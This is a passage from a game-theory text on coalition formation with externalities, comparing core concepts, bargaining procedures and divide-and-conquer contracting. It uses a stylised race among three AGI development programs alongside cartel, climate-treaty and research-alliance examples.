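With cubed compute and W = 75, whether an agreement among all three programs is stable depends only on what a departing coalition expects the others to do. Under the merger expectation, the programs can agree on 43 for A and 16 each for B and C. A and either partner then have 59 together, more than the 57.9 they could get by leaving, and B and C have 32 together, more than the 30 they could get by leaving. Under the singleton expectation, A would need at least 48 to stay and B and C would need at least 30 together, for a total of 78, which is 3 more than the prize.

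At powers below about 1.6, the pairs set the threshold under both expectations and the belief makes no difference. At very high powers, the thresholds approach 90 and 75. A race is worth 60 in total, so there is also a range in which the joint project would be worth more than a race but no division of it is stable under either belief. With squared compute, this range runs from 60 to 69. (Whether bargaining would bring the programs together anyway is a separate question.)

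The original W of 100 is well above all these thresholds. A's share can be anything from 40 to 70 under the singleton expectation and from 30 to 70 under the merger expectation. The extended Shapley values calculated earlier for this race, which give A between 47.33 and 51.33, are in both cores.

### Would B and C really unite?

The thresholds of 70 and 78 combine two forecasts that cannot both be right. A wants 40 or 48 because it expects B and C to stay apart, while B and C want 30 because they expect to leave together. In any race that could take place, the three programs are worth only 60 in total. The definition of the gamma-core permits this inconsistency because it uses a separate forecast for each coalition and doesn't require the forecasts to agree. But if B and C can unite well enough to threaten to leave as a pair, A has little reason to expect them to stay apart after it leaves.

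The recursive core removes this inconsistency. After A leaves, B and C are worth 30 together. Apart, they are worth 20 with squared compute and 12 with cubed compute, so they unite and A gets 30. If B leaves, A and C also gain by uniting. The recursive core of the race is therefore the same as the delta-core, with thresholds of 69 and 72.9. Huang and Sjöström prove more generally that outsiders always unite if merging always strictly raises the joint worth of the coalitions that merge and the recursive core is not empty.

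Under the recursive core, the remaining players don't always merge. In Ray's cartel of three firms, the two that remain after one leaves earn 16 together and 18 apart, so they split up, which makes leaving unprofitable. The table compares this cartel with the treaty and the race.

| Game | Worth of the grand coalition | Smallest worth needed, singleton expectation | Smallest worth needed, merger expectation | The other two after one leaves: worth apart, worth together |
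|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 36 | 27 | 48 | 18, 16 |
| Climate treaty | 24 | 9 | 27 | 0, 6 |
| AGI race, compute squared | W | 70 | 69 | 20, 30 (if A leaves) |
| AGI race, compute cubed | W | 78 | 72.9 | 12, 30 (if A leaves) |

In the climate treaty, the two remaining countries earn 6 together and nothing apart, so by this reasoning they would keep cooperating without the third, and the treaty would have no stable division. Chander's 2003 paper argues that farsighted countries would break up anyway, each giving up 3 for a while to get 8 later. Once they stop cooperating, all three countries get 0, so the one that left has a reason to come back, and everyone gets 8 when it does.

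This assumes that the countries can negotiate again and that the one that left will give in. Chander's evidence is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which cannot come into force until all the current and potential nuclear powers have joined. Chander also asks whether the other countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States refused to take part. They did not, and it came into force without the United States in 2005.

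The argument is much weaker in a race, where B and C would help A by separating. A would rise from 30 to 40 with squared compute, or to 48 with cubed compute, and would have less reason to return. B and C would put more pressure on A by staying together, which is also best for them in the short run.

Chander's 2015 paper nevertheless arrives at the gamma-core for games with negative externalities, by a different route. It proposes a strong-core, in which a coalition can object to a division by pointing to any partition where it would be better off, provided that no coalition of two or more players in that partition would be worse off. If A, B and C divide 75 into 43, 16 and 16, A can object that it would get 48 if all three raced separately. B and C would be much worse off, but this doesn't block the objection because they are single players. A's objection is convincing, however, only if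 something prevents B and C from uniting once all three have separated. Together they could reduce A to 30, and A would then do better to accept the original 43.

### When rivals cannot unite

Huang and Sjöström quote an old warning from Aumann and Jacques Drèze that acting together "may be difficult, costly, or illegal". For example, antitrust law could forbid two companies from merging, and governments might not trust each other with their most valuable technology.

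Suppose that B and C can never form a coalition by themselves, although either can still join A, and all three can unite. A can then safely expect 40 if it leaves, because B and C will remain separate. A stable division also no longer has to give B and C at least 30 together, because they cannot leave as a pair. With squared compute, a stable division now exists for any W of at least 60. At exactly 60, A gets 48 and B and C get 6 each. At W = 100, A's largest stable share rises from 70 to 88.

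These figures use Huang and Sjöström's definition, in which a group leaves as a single coalition. Kóczy also allows a group to leave and immediately split up. B and C could then leave together and race separately, getting 10 each, which raises the smallest W from 60 to 64. Huang and Sjöström call the difference between the two definitions rather technical, but here it affects whether a project worth 62 has a stable division.

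An inability to make binding agreements would keep B and C apart less reliably than a ban would. With squared compute, it would be enough, since they would be worth 20 separately and 18 together. With cubed compute, they would be worth only 12 separately and would unite even if they had to race each other for the prize afterward.

### Beliefs with probabilities

A program that left would probably not be certain either way. In the framework of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, where a coalition assigns probabilities to the possible arrangements of outsiders, the singleton and merger expectations are the two extreme cases. With cubed compute, if A thinks that B and C will unite with probability p, it expects 48 − 18p outside. Adding the 30 that B and C can get together gives the condition

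W ≥ 78 − 18p

At W = 75, this holds if p is at least 1/6, so a stable division can exist even if A thinks its rivals probably would not unite. The beliefs of B and C do not affect the threshold.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos look for general conditions under which the core is not empty. They consider only symmetric games, in which coalitions of equal size in the same partition have the same worth, and ask when equal division is stable. Their main condition is that when the number of players rises from n to n + 1, the worth a coalition expects if it leaves falls to at most n/(n + 1) of its previous level. If the grand coalition's worth does not fall, each player's equal share stays at or above n/(n + 1) of its previous level, so a coalition that had no reason to leave before still has none.

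With positive externalities, the condition requires a coalition to give less weight to large blocs of outsiders as the number of players grows. With three players, each must also think it sufficiently unlikely that the other two would unite. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify such beliefs by arguing that large groups find it harder to coordinate. With negative externalities, a coalition must instead give more weight to large blocs as the number of players grows. The coordination argument then counts against the condition, because a program with many rivals should find it less likely that they would all unite.

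Their paper works out the positive case in detail and briefly treats the negative case as its mirror image, but one step does not carry over. With positive externalities, members of a small coalition earn more each than members of a large one, so a pair isn't tempted to leave an equal division among three. In a race, the larger coalition usually does better. Suppose three programs have 1 unit of compute each, and strength is compute squared. Each is worth 20 when all are separate, while a pair is worth 48 and leaves the third with 12. A united project worth 65 would exceed the combined worth of 60 in either race, but giving every pair at least 48 would take 72. A pair faces only one outsider, so its beliefs about how outsiders will organize cannot change this. The result for negative externalities therefore needs a further limit on what pairs can earn.

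For these three equal programs, the threshold is 72 under either expectation. In the original example, the expectation matters only because A is larger than its rivals, and a theory of symmetric games leaves out differences in size.

### Looking only one step ahead

*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) studies players who consider only the immediate result of leaving. Each partner they leave behind ends up alone, as in Hart and Kurz's gamma model, and all other coalitions stay as they were. There are no side payments, and each player ranks the possible partitions.

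Even with these simple expectations, there may be no stable partition. In one three-player example, player 1 most wants to pair with 3, player 2 with 1, and player 3 with 2. Whichever pair forms, one of its members can find a partner who also prefers to switch. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that the core is not empty if two conditions hold. All players must agree on which partitions are the best few, though they may rank those few differently, and for any two of those partitions, some coalition in the first must unanimously prefer it to the second. The core then consists of exactly those partitions, even if the abandoned partners are free to regroup. The easiest case is a joint project that every member prefers to all the alternatives.

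They also find a class of preferences for which expectations hardly matter. If players care first about who is in their own coalition, and consider the other coalitions only to break ties, cautious and optimistic players end up with the same stable partitions. The AGI race falls outside this class because how a player's rivals are grouped can change which coalition it prefers. Suppose A and B would divide their 54 in proportion to compute, giving A 36. Alone, A would get 40 if its rivals are separate and 30 if they are united, so it would rather be alone than with B only if they are separate.

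### Axioms for expectations

One can ask what properties a reasonable forecasting rule should have, rather than defend one forecast directly. Bloch and van den Nouweland did this with axioms in *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games* (2014), much as Shapley had done for the division of gains. One axiom, subset consistency, links a coalition's forecast to the forecasts of smaller groups within it. Others concern whether the forecast should depend on how the players were organized before anyone left.

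If the forecast should depend on how the outsiders were organized before the departure, subset consistency leaves only the projection rule, under which the outsiders do not react. *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* (Abe and Funaki, 2018) illustrates the rule with five players in two coalitions, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. If players 2 and 3 leave to form a pair, player 1 is alone, and 4 and 5 stay together. If the forecast should not depend on the earlier partition, subset consistency leaves only the exogenous rules, which fix the arrangement of outsiders in advance. The singleton and merger expectations are both exogenous rules.

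Bloch and van den Nouweland show that only the pessimistic rule, under which a coalition expects the outsiders to choose the arrangement that is worst for it, always produces a superadditive characteristic function. The singleton expectation fails to do so in the race with cubed compute. At W = 75, it gives A 48 and BC 30, a total of 78, so the grand coalition appears to be worth less than its parts. Yet the partition function itself is superadditive, since A and BC would earn a total of only 60 against each other. The pessimistic rule avoids the problem by giving 30 to each side.

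Bloch and van den Nouweland regard the projection and pessimistic cores as the natural candidates for studying stability. In the climate treaty, a country that leaves can expect 9 under the projection rule, because the others continue without it, and 0 under the pessimistic rule. For a program that leaves a joint project of all three in the AGI race, both rules give the merger expectation. The projection rule gives a different result if the programs start from another partition. If A leaves a project with only B, all three programs are then separate, and A expects 40 or 48, even though B and C would both gain by merging soon afterward.

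## Do negative externalities push everyone into one project?

Negative externalities may not push every program into one project, because the members of a coalition also have to want the newcomer, and they may do better with a weak rival than with another partner who takes a share of the gains. Outsiders do have a reason to join. In the AGI race, a program that faces the other two together gets only 6 or 30, so it would gladly join them. In Chander's climate treaty, where the externalities are positive, every country would like to stay out while the other two cooperate. These incentives fit a common view in economics that positive externalities keep coalitions small and negative ones make them large.

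### Buying partners one at a time

Eric Maskin defended a version of the common view in his 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society. In his bargaining procedure, players enter in a fixed order. The first offers the second a payment to join. If the second accepts, the first makes an offer to the third on behalf of both. If the second refuses, the two bid against each other for the third. Maskin's main result is that the grand coalition forms if externalities are negative or absent, but may not form if they are positive.

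Suppose that the order in the AGI race is A, B, C and B refuses A's offer. A gets 54 with C and 30 if B takes C, so winning C is worth 24 to A. It is also worth 24 to B, which gets 30 with C and 6 without it. They bid the price up to 24, which leaves A with 30 and B with 6 whoever wins. B will therefore accept an offer of 6. C will also accept 6, because it would get only that much alone against A and B together. A pays each of them 6 and keeps 88.

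If B or C goes first, it keeps 64, A gets 30 and the remaining program gets 6. Averaged over all six orders, A gets 49.33, and B and C get 25.33 each. These averages match the shares under McQuillin's value because a program that refuses always ends up facing united rivals.

Positive externalities change the first player's choice. In the public-good game, the pairs are worth 12, 13 and 14, all three players together are worth 24, and anyone outside a pair gets 9. If player 2 refuses player 1's offer, the two bid for player 3, who is worth 13 − 9 = 4 to player 1 and 14 − 9 = 5 to player 2. Player 2 wins at a price of 4 and keeps 10, while player 1 gets 9 without joining. To bring in both of the others, player 1 would have to pay them 10 and 9, leaving 5 of the 24. Player 1 therefore stays out, and the total is 23 rather than 24.

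Maskin's proofs cover only three players. De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, found a game with four players, a, b, c and d, in which the procedure fails to unite all four even without externalities. All four together are worth 120, b and c are worth 100 as a pair, and a and d are worth 10 as a pair. Player a moves first and would have to pay b 100, because b can get that much with c. Player c would then demand 29, which it could get by joining d instead. These payments total 129, more than the 120 all four could earn together, so a pairs with d, and b pairs with c. The two pairs earn 110 in total. A slight change to the game makes the externalities strictly negative without changing the outcome.

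### Choosing whom to bargain with

De Clippel and Serrano also studied a simpler process in which players first choose their partners, and each coalition then divides its worth by a rule that extends the Shapley value. In one example without externalities, players a, b and c are worth 18 together, a and b are worth 16, a and c 14, and b and c 12. The Shapley value would give them 7, 6 and 5 in the grand coalition, but a and b get 8 each as a pair, so they prefer to leave c out, although this lowers the total worth by 2.

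In the AGI race, if A and B formed a project together, A would get 42 of their 54 and B would get 12. If B and C did, they would get 15 each from their 30. If all three join one project, any efficient, symmetric and monotonic rule gives A at least 48, and B and C at least 23 each. Every program therefore prefers the project of all three to any alternative.

This depends on how much the joint project is worth. Suppose it is worth 70 instead of 100, which lowers every share by 10. B and C would then get 14.33 each under the externality-free value and 15.33 each under McQuillin's. They would get 15 each as a pair, so under the externality-free value they would form their own project and race against A. But the 70 could be divided stably, with 40 for A and 15 each for B and C. Adopting a sharing rule before the members commit can therefore prevent a project that freer bargaining might have produced.

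### Who decides on admission?

In these examples, a merger goes ahead only if the players involved agree to it. Other admission rules can lead to different coalitions even when the payoffs are the same. Francis Bloch's 1995 model of research alliances shows this, and Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2014) use the model in *Contractually Stable Alliances* to compare rules for joining and leaving.

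In Bloch's model, n identical firms sell the same product. Firms in an alliance share research, which lowers each member's costs by a fixed amount for every firm in the alliance, but they still compete with each other for customers. A firm's profit is (V/(n + 1))², where

V = k + (n + 1)a − (sum of the squared sizes of all alliances)

Here a is the size of the firm's own alliance, k reflects the size of the market, and costs are measured in units that make the saving 1 per member. When outsiders merge, the sum of squares rises and everyone else's profit falls, so externalities are negative.

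If an alliance of a firms faces a single alliance of all the others, its members' profit depends on

(n + 1)a − a² − (n − a)²

This is largest when a = (3n + 1)/4. Until the alliance reaches that size, its members gain more from the lower costs that another firm brings than they lose by strengthening a competitor, but after that they prefer to keep the next firm out. In Bloch's bargaining game, firms take turns proposing alliances, and an alliance forms only if every firm invited to it accepts. The result is an alliance of the size nearest to (3n + 1)/4 and a smaller one of all the remaining firms. The larger alliance has 6 members out of 8, or 75 out of 100, which fits the usual description of it as three quarters of the industry.

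The table shows profits for eight firms when k = 42, the case that Mauleon and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Sizes of the alliances | Profit of each firm in the larger alliance | Profit of each firm in the smaller alliance | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.9 | – | 246.9 |
| 7 and 1 | 37.3 | 0.01 | 261.4 |
| 6 and 2 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 242.2 |
| 5 and 3 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 218.8 |
| 4 and 4 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 209.0 |

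When the players split into alliances of six and two, either outsider would gain enormously by joining the six. The six would lose by admitting one outsider and lose much more by admitting both. The members want others left out because being left out is so harmful in this model.

The mobile phone industry of the 1990s had an alliance of this kind. Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel made their patents on the GSM standard available to each other but not to firms such as Philips and Bull. In 1996 the five had 85% of the market for GSM infrastructure and handsets.

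Sang-Seung Yi compared three sets of rules in 1997: open membership, unanimity and binding agreements. His examples of negative externalities were research coalitions and customs unions. Under open membership, a firm can join any alliance by announcing that it is a member. The only equilibrium in Bloch's model under this rule is an alliance of all eight firms, because nobody can stop an outsider from joining. But this equilibrium holds only if firms act one at a time. Six firms that moved together to a new alliance would raise their profits from 30.9 to 38.7, provided the other two didn't follow them.

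Requiring every member's consent splits the eight firms into coalitions of six and two, at least in Bloch's game. Yi's comparison takes its binding agreements from a 1997 theory by Ray and Vohra, in which coalitions can break up but cannot merge. Under these rules, the most concentrated stable arrangement is five and three. The same payoffs therefore produce a largest alliance of eight, six or five firms, depending on the rules.

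Stability also depends on the rules for leaving an alliance. Mauleon and colleagues found that if every partner must consent to a change, the alliance of all firms is stable, and so is any division into two unequal alliances. If a majority is enough, no arrangement of eight or more firms is stable.

Suppose eight firms form alliances of six and two. Five of the six can raise their profits from 38.7 to 40.1 by expelling the sixth, which then joins the two outsiders, making the alliances five and three. Two of the three then leave the third and join the five, and all seven members of the new alliance gain. Next, six of the seven expel the seventh, raising their profits from 37.3 to 41.5. The expelled firm joins the only other outsider, which returns the alliances to six and two.

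Majority exit works better when externalities are positive. In a cartel, the firms that want to leave are usually a small group, since they profit from the high price that the others maintain. The remaining firms are a majority and can block them. With negative externalities, a large group wants to get rid of a small one, so the majority has to be restrained.

Even unanimous consent might not preserve the alliance of all eight if firms could pay each other. Mauleon and colleagues conclude that it would, but they add up the firms' V instead of their profits. An alliance of seven and one outsider earn 14.5 more in total profit than the alliance of eight, so the seven could pay the eighth to leave and still earn more. The alliance of eight is better for society only because consumers gain from its lower costs.

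In the AGI race, A and B have a stronger reason to admit C, because this ends the race and raises the total from 60 to 100. They could still refuse if the terms of admission were fixed. Suppose the united project were worth only 75 and its members had to share it equally. A and B would then get 50 between them, less than the 54 they get without C. If they could instead admit C and give it 10, they would keep 65, and C would have more than the 6 it gets outside.

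### The right to make proposals

*Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies bargaining in which each proposer is chosen at random. The proposer names a coalition and a payment for each of its other members. If they all accept, the coalition forms and can never grow. If anyone refuses, the next proposer is chosen after a delay.

Montero assumes that no set of coalitions loses by merging, even when three or more merge at once. Agreement is then immediate, but not always on the grand coalition. In one example, three players are worth 9 together, 8 in any pair and nothing alone. If everyone always proposed the grand coalition, each player could expect 3. A patient proposer would have to give almost 3 to each partner, so it does better to bring in only one and divide 8. The excluded player gets nothing, and the total falls from 9 to 8. This game has no externalities,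 so they can't be why the grand coalition fails to form.

In general, if the grand coalition always forms, each player's expected share is the coalition's worth times the player's probability of being the proposer. Patient players accept these shares only if no coalition could expect more by forming separately, given how the others would respond.

If A, B and C are equally likely to propose, each expects 33.33 from a joint project worth 100. That is enough to keep A in the project, because if A stayed alone, B and C would unite and leave it with 30. The project must be worth at least 90 to keep A in, since a third of anything less would be below 30.

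| Chances of proposing for A, B and C | Expected shares of 100 | Smallest worth at which patient programs always form the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33 | 90 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 50, 25, 25 | 72 |

If each program's chance to propose is proportional to its compute, A and either partner set the limit, because together they can get 54 by leaving the third program out. Under the merger expectation, a stable division exists whenever the joint project is worth at least 69, so at 75 three programs with equal rights to propose could fail to reach an agreement that would suit them all. Equal rights are a disadvantage here because the programs differ in what they can get outside the project.

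Montero also compares this procedure with one in which whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. That rule helps the players who receive offers and tends to produce equal shares even among very unequal players. Neither procedure is always more efficient.

### When every merger pays and the total falls

So far the danger has been that a worthwhile project fails to form. Negative externalities can also draw players into a grand coalition that makes them worse off. In this small game, three identical players are best off apart:

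| How the players organize | Worths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 10, 10, 10 | 30 |
| Two together, one apart | 21 for the pair, 1 for the outsider | 22 |
| All together | 23 | 23 |

Two players who merge gain 1 between them, but the outsider loses 9. If the outsider then joins the pair, the three gain 1 between them, because the total rises from 22 to 23. Each merger benefits those who take part in it, but the two mergers together reduce the total from 30 to 23. The game is superadditive, but its grand coalition is inefficient, a possibility Hafalir pointed out in 2007.

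Players fall into this trap under Maskin's procedure. If the second player refuses to join, the first two bid up to 20 for the third, and both end up with 1. The first player can therefore buy the others for 1 each and keep 21. Players who don't know their place in the order get 7.67 on average, but they would each get 10 if merging were impossible.

The grand coalition can be worth less than its parts only if the united players cannot do what they did separately. The three towns with their water plants could, but a merged research program, for instance, might have to abandon all but one of its members' approaches.

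The trap does not arise in the AGI race as given. The programs earn a total of 60 in any race, so the last merger benefits them only if the joint project is worth more than that. But suppose a race between equals is more dangerous than a three-way race, with a survival chance of 0.5 instead of 0.6. B and C still gain by uniting, since together they get 25 instead of 20, while A falls from 40 to 25. If a joint project of all three is worth 55, A will now join it, because 55 is more than the 50 the two sides get in total, even though it is less than the 60 the three programs had at the start.

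Hafalir proposed a stronger condition that rules this out. It adapts convexity, the idea that a player contributes more to a larger coalition. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, state it for any two coalitions S and T, which may overlap. Let Q be any arrangement of the players who are in neither. In the formula, each bracket gives a coalition and then the coalitions outside it:

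v(S ∪ T; Q) + v(S ∩ T; S∖T, T∖S, Q) ≥ v(S; T∖S, Q) + v(T; S∖T, Q)

S ∩ T contains the players in both coalitions, and S∖T contains those in S but not in T. If the condition holds, no partition has a larger total worth than the grand coalition.

With three players, one can see why. Let S be players 1 and 2, and T be players 2 and 3. The condition requires that

v(123) ≥ v(12) + v(23) − v(2 when all are separate)

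If S and T don't overlap, the condition is just superadditivity, so each pair is worth at least as much as its two members are worth apart. Replacing each pair's worth with the sum of its members' separate worths counts player 2 twice, and the last term subtracts the extra count. The right side then equals the total when all three players are separate. In the small game, the condition would require the grand coalition to be worth at least 21 + 21 − 10 = 32, but it is worth only 23.

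With a joint project worth 100, the AGI race meets Hafalir's condition, which requires the project to be worth at least 54 + 30 − 10 = 74. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the joint project to be the best arrangement in total. A project worth between 60 and 74 would still be the best, even though it fails the condition.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues suggest a stricter version of superadditivity that also guarantees an efficient grand coalition. Under this version, the worths being added can come from different partitions. In the small game, a player is worth 10 when all are separate, and the other two are worth 21 as a pair. The sum of 31 exceeds the grand coalition's 23, so the game fails the condition. For the race, the corresponding sum is A's 40 plus B and C's 30, so the threshold is 70, the same as for a stable division under the singleton expectation.

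### Agreements built on earlier agreements

In Bloch's and Montero's models, a coalition can't admit anyone after it forms. Real alliances can expand, merge or dissolve, so a bad initial set of coalitions may not matter in the long run. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) examines this with a model in which coalitions can sign further agreements on top of existing ones. Everyone covered by an agreement must consent to it. In one version, a single member can cancel an agreement, which also cancels every larger agreement built on it.

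The members of a new agreement share the surplus it creates, measured from the situation just before they signed. As a result, the order of signing affects the final division. In the AGI race with equal bargaining weights, it does so as follows:

| Order of agreements | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 53.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| B and C first, then A | 43.33 | 28.33 | 28.33 |
| A and B first, then C | 55.33 | 25.33 | 19.33 |
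| A and C first, then B | 55.33 | 19.33 | 25.33 |

If B and C sign first, they get 15 each and A's worth falls to 30. Uniting with A then adds 40 to the total, or 13.33 for each program. Any pair that signs first does better than it would in a single three-way agreement, if the interim period is short. B and C gain most by choosing each other. A's final share can range from 43.33 to 55.33, whereas an extended Shapley value that satisfies monotonicity can only give A between 48 and 52.67.

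Heitzig proves that an agreement among all the players lasts once they reach it, however patient they are. It is harder to prove that they reach one, but they do if they are impatient enough, if there are only three of them (apart from some cases with ties), or if every player prefers every possible version of the grand coalition to every arrangement without it. The race also meets this last condition. A gets at least 43.33 in the joint project and at most 42 without it, and B and C each get at least 19.33 in it and at most 15 without it.

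With four or more players, nobody has ruled out an endless random cycle of agreements and cancellations. The likely obstacle to a universal agreement is that whoever benefits from the present situation can veto the agreement, because it would make that situation the baseline for sharing. Patience makes this worse, since players who can negotiate again almost immediately, as automated negotiators could, lose very little by holding out for better terms.

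Under a different sharing rule, members divide the change in their long-run payoffs instead of their current ones. If every agreement also raises its members' combined long-run payoff, n players unite after at most n − 1 mergers. But the whole analysis assumes that the grand coalition has the largest total worth. In the game where three separate players earn 30 and the grand coalition only 23, guaranteeing that everyone unites would lower the total payoff.

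Heitzig's results do not depend on the sign of the externalities. The motivating example is a set of linked carbon markets, where outsiders usually benefit from other countries' emission cuts. But a country that sells many emission permits could prefer a smaller market without a competing seller, so a coalition's members can have a reason to exclude others even when the coalition benefits outsiders.

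### Treaties that members want to leave

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, also ask how the path to an agreement should affect the division of its gains. They call pollution a negative externality in the ordinary sense that it harms others, but in the sense used for partition functions, the externalities are positive, as in Chander's treaty.

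In the model, countries join or leave a single coalition one at a time, and a country is more likely to move if it has more to gain. Each country's share is its marginal contribution along the path the coalition actually followed. If all orders of joining were equally likely and no country ever left, a country's average share would be its Shapley value.

Their main example has four countries. Pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. If leaving is free, every path ends with a coalition of two. If leaving costs at least 1.424, which is what country 4 would gain by quitting, the coalition of all four becomes stable. It forms only if country 4 is the first member, because country 4 never wants to join an existing coalition, so about 81% of paths still end with a coalition of two.

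The order of joining also affects the shares. Country 3 gets 4.369 if it joins last, but only 1.813 if it joins second, right after country 4. These shares have little influence on whether the coalition grows, because countries decide at each step by comparing what they would earn before any redistribution. The sharing rule matters only when the model discards paths that would leave some country with less than it could get alone. The exit cost makes the large coalition possible.

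An exit cost could also stabilize a joint AGI project. Under the merger expectation, a project worth 65 has no stable division, although the programs would earn only 60 in a race. If any group that left had to bear a cost of 2.67, a division giving 37.67 to A and 13.67 each to B and C would be stable. But an exit cost applies only to members who want to leave, so it gives A and B no reason to admit C. It also wouldn't protect C after it joined if A and B could expel it without bearing the cost themselves.

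## Who gains when staying out gets worse as others join?

If neither B nor C joins A, C is worth 10. If B joins and C stays out, C is worth 6. C's fallback, which is what it would get by refusing an offer, therefore depends on whether B accepts one, and A can influence B's answer. A penalty for leaving has to be part of an agreement, but in a race with negative externalities, staying out gets worse simply because others have joined.

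### One signature lowers the price of the next

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied this situation in a general model that covers ten kinds of deal, from corporate takeovers to patent licenses. A leader makes public offers to several others, who accept or refuse at the same time. The leader has to give each of them only slightly more than its fallback when everyone else accepts, so

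leader's profit = total worth of the agreement − sum of the others' fallbacks

If the fallbacks are fixed, the leader does best by making the total as large as possible. If the fallbacks depend on who else signs, the leader can also gain by lowering them.

Suppose A offers B and C a fixed payment each for joining, and they answer separately. If each expects the other to sign, each has a fallback of 6. Just over 6 apiece is then enough, and A keeps almost 88 of the 100, as in Maskin's procedure. But this works only if A can count on those expectations. With an offer of just over 6, B's payoffs are:

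| | C signs | C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| B signs | just over 6 | just over 6 |
| B refuses | 6 | 10 |

B and C should each sign if they expect the other to sign, and refuse if they expect the other to refuse. There are two equilibria, and B and C both prefer the one in which they refuse and get 10 each.

A can avoid this risk by offering B just over 10 and C just over 6. B then does better by signing, whether or not C signs. C can work this out and expects to face A and B together if it refuses, so it signs too. A keeps about 84. Economists call this a divide-and-conquer offer. The extra 4 for B means A no longer depends on what B and C expect of each other.

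C also has good reason to believe that A would go ahead without it. A and B are worth 54 together, so A would still have 44 after paying B 10, more than the 40 it gets when all three race separately.

Threats are less credible when externalities are positive. In Chander's climate treaty, a country gets 9 by staying out while the other two cooperate. A leader who made simple offers would have to pay each partner 9, leaving 6 of the 24 for itself. Segal shows that the leader does best to demand unanimity, so that nobody cooperates if anyone refuses. A country that refuses then gets 0, but to carry out the threat the leader would have to give up a worthwhile agreement with the other country. With negative externalities, the harshest threat is to go ahead with everyone else if one party refuses, and in the race A would want to do that anyway.

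Segal also found that, under fairly general conditions, parties sign too many agreements when those agreements harm whoever refuses. Suppose the joint project were worth only 58, less than the 60 the programs earn in total in any race. If A could sign both rivals for just over 6 each, it would keep just under 46. If it signed only B, it would have to pay 10 and would keep 44. A would therefore unite all three programs even though this lowers the total.

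Exclusive contracts are a commercial example. A monopolist asks buyers to promise not to buy from a rival. The more buyers sign, the less likely a rival is to enter the market, so each signature hurts the buyers who haven't signed. Segal and Michael Whinston found that when buyers decide one after another, they may all sign without being paid, even though they would all be better off if nobody signed.

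### Do limits on the leader help?

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines two restrictions on a leader: it cannot steer the others toward the equilibrium it prefers, and it cannot offer them different contracts. In the race, the first restriction lowers A's share from 88 to 84. If A also has to offer B and C the same fixed payment, it must give each just over 10 to be sure both join, and it keeps 80.

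A can get around both restrictions if it can make each payment depend on the other program's answer. Segal's 1999 paper describes contracts of this kind. A could promise each program just over 6 if both sign, and just over 10 if only that program signs. Each program then does better by signing, whatever the other does, so both sign and A never has to pay the higher amount. B and C have identical contracts, and A gets 88 again. B and C are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by signing but both would be better off if both refused.

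Secret offers don't protect them either. Suppose B and C each see only their own offer and have what economists call passive beliefs. Even if one gets a surprising offer, it still assumes the other's offer is as expected. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can't be an equilibrium in this case. In the race, if B expects C to sign, B will settle for just over 6, so A has no reason to pay it 10. And if B and C each expected the other to refuse, A could secretly offer each of them just over 10 and sign both. In the only equilibrium, both sign for just over 6.

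The leader must also decide who gets the better offer. Suppose B is the leader. If B gives C the better offer, it pays C 10 and A 30, and keeps 60. If B gives A the better offer, it pays A 40 and C 6, and keeps 54. B prefers to secure C first because C's signature lowers A's fallback by 10, while A's signature lowers C's by only 4. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, derives a similar rule for a large class of games. The leader ranks the others by a weight and designs the offers so that each accepts in turn, starting with the lowest weight. In the race, the weights are proportional to these losses, which are 4 for C and 10 for A.

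### Can B and C hold out?

B and C might agree to refuse together. In the model of Genicot and Ray (2006), *Contracts and externalities*, an agent's fallback is higher when more of the others are still free of any contract. Even though the agents in this model never fail to coordinate, they can't keep the payoff they would have if they all stayed free.

If the leader can approach each agent only once, there is a single equilibrium, with two phases. The leader first makes good offers to some agents simultaneously. It then approaches the rest one at a time with much lower offers, close to the worst fallback. The three-program race is a small version of this, with a good offer to B and a poor one to C. Communication would stop B and C from accepting 6 each when they could both refuse and get 10 each, but it would not stop B from accepting slightly more than 10.

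If the leader can return to agents who have refused, there are several equilibria. In some of them the agents delay the leader, but they always give in eventually. Genicot and Ray (2003) add in the working paper *Contracts and Externalities* that the longest possible delay grows without limit as the agents become more patient. Even so, the agents' average payoff stays below what they would get if they all remained free, and the gap doesn't disappear. Refusing is worthwhile only while the others refuse too, so an agent that expects them to give in has a reason to sign early, while the terms are still good.

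Bloch and Gomes (2004), in *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options*, studied a version of Segal's model in which bargaining takes time, and also found two steps when externalities are negative. The leader first signs a group that could do the most damage to the rest, then collects payments from the others by threatening to go ahead without them. When externalities are positive, the leader signs everyone at once.

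Gomes (2005), in *Multilateral Contracting with Externalities*, studied contracts that the parties can renegotiate over time, and found no delays in bargaining when the grand coalition is efficient. In that case, externalities mainly affect how the members divide the gains.

B and C could do much better by merging before talking to A. Each side would then have a fallback of 30, and splitting the gain equally would give each 50, as in McQuillin's argument.

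| How the programs negotiate | A | B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| A can count on B and C each expecting the other to sign | 88 | 12 |
| A makes a divide-and-conquer offer | 84 | 16 |
| A has to make both the same fixed offer | 80 | 20 |
| B and C merge, and A makes them a final offer | 70 | 30 |
| B and C merge, and the two sides split the gain equally | 50 | 50 |

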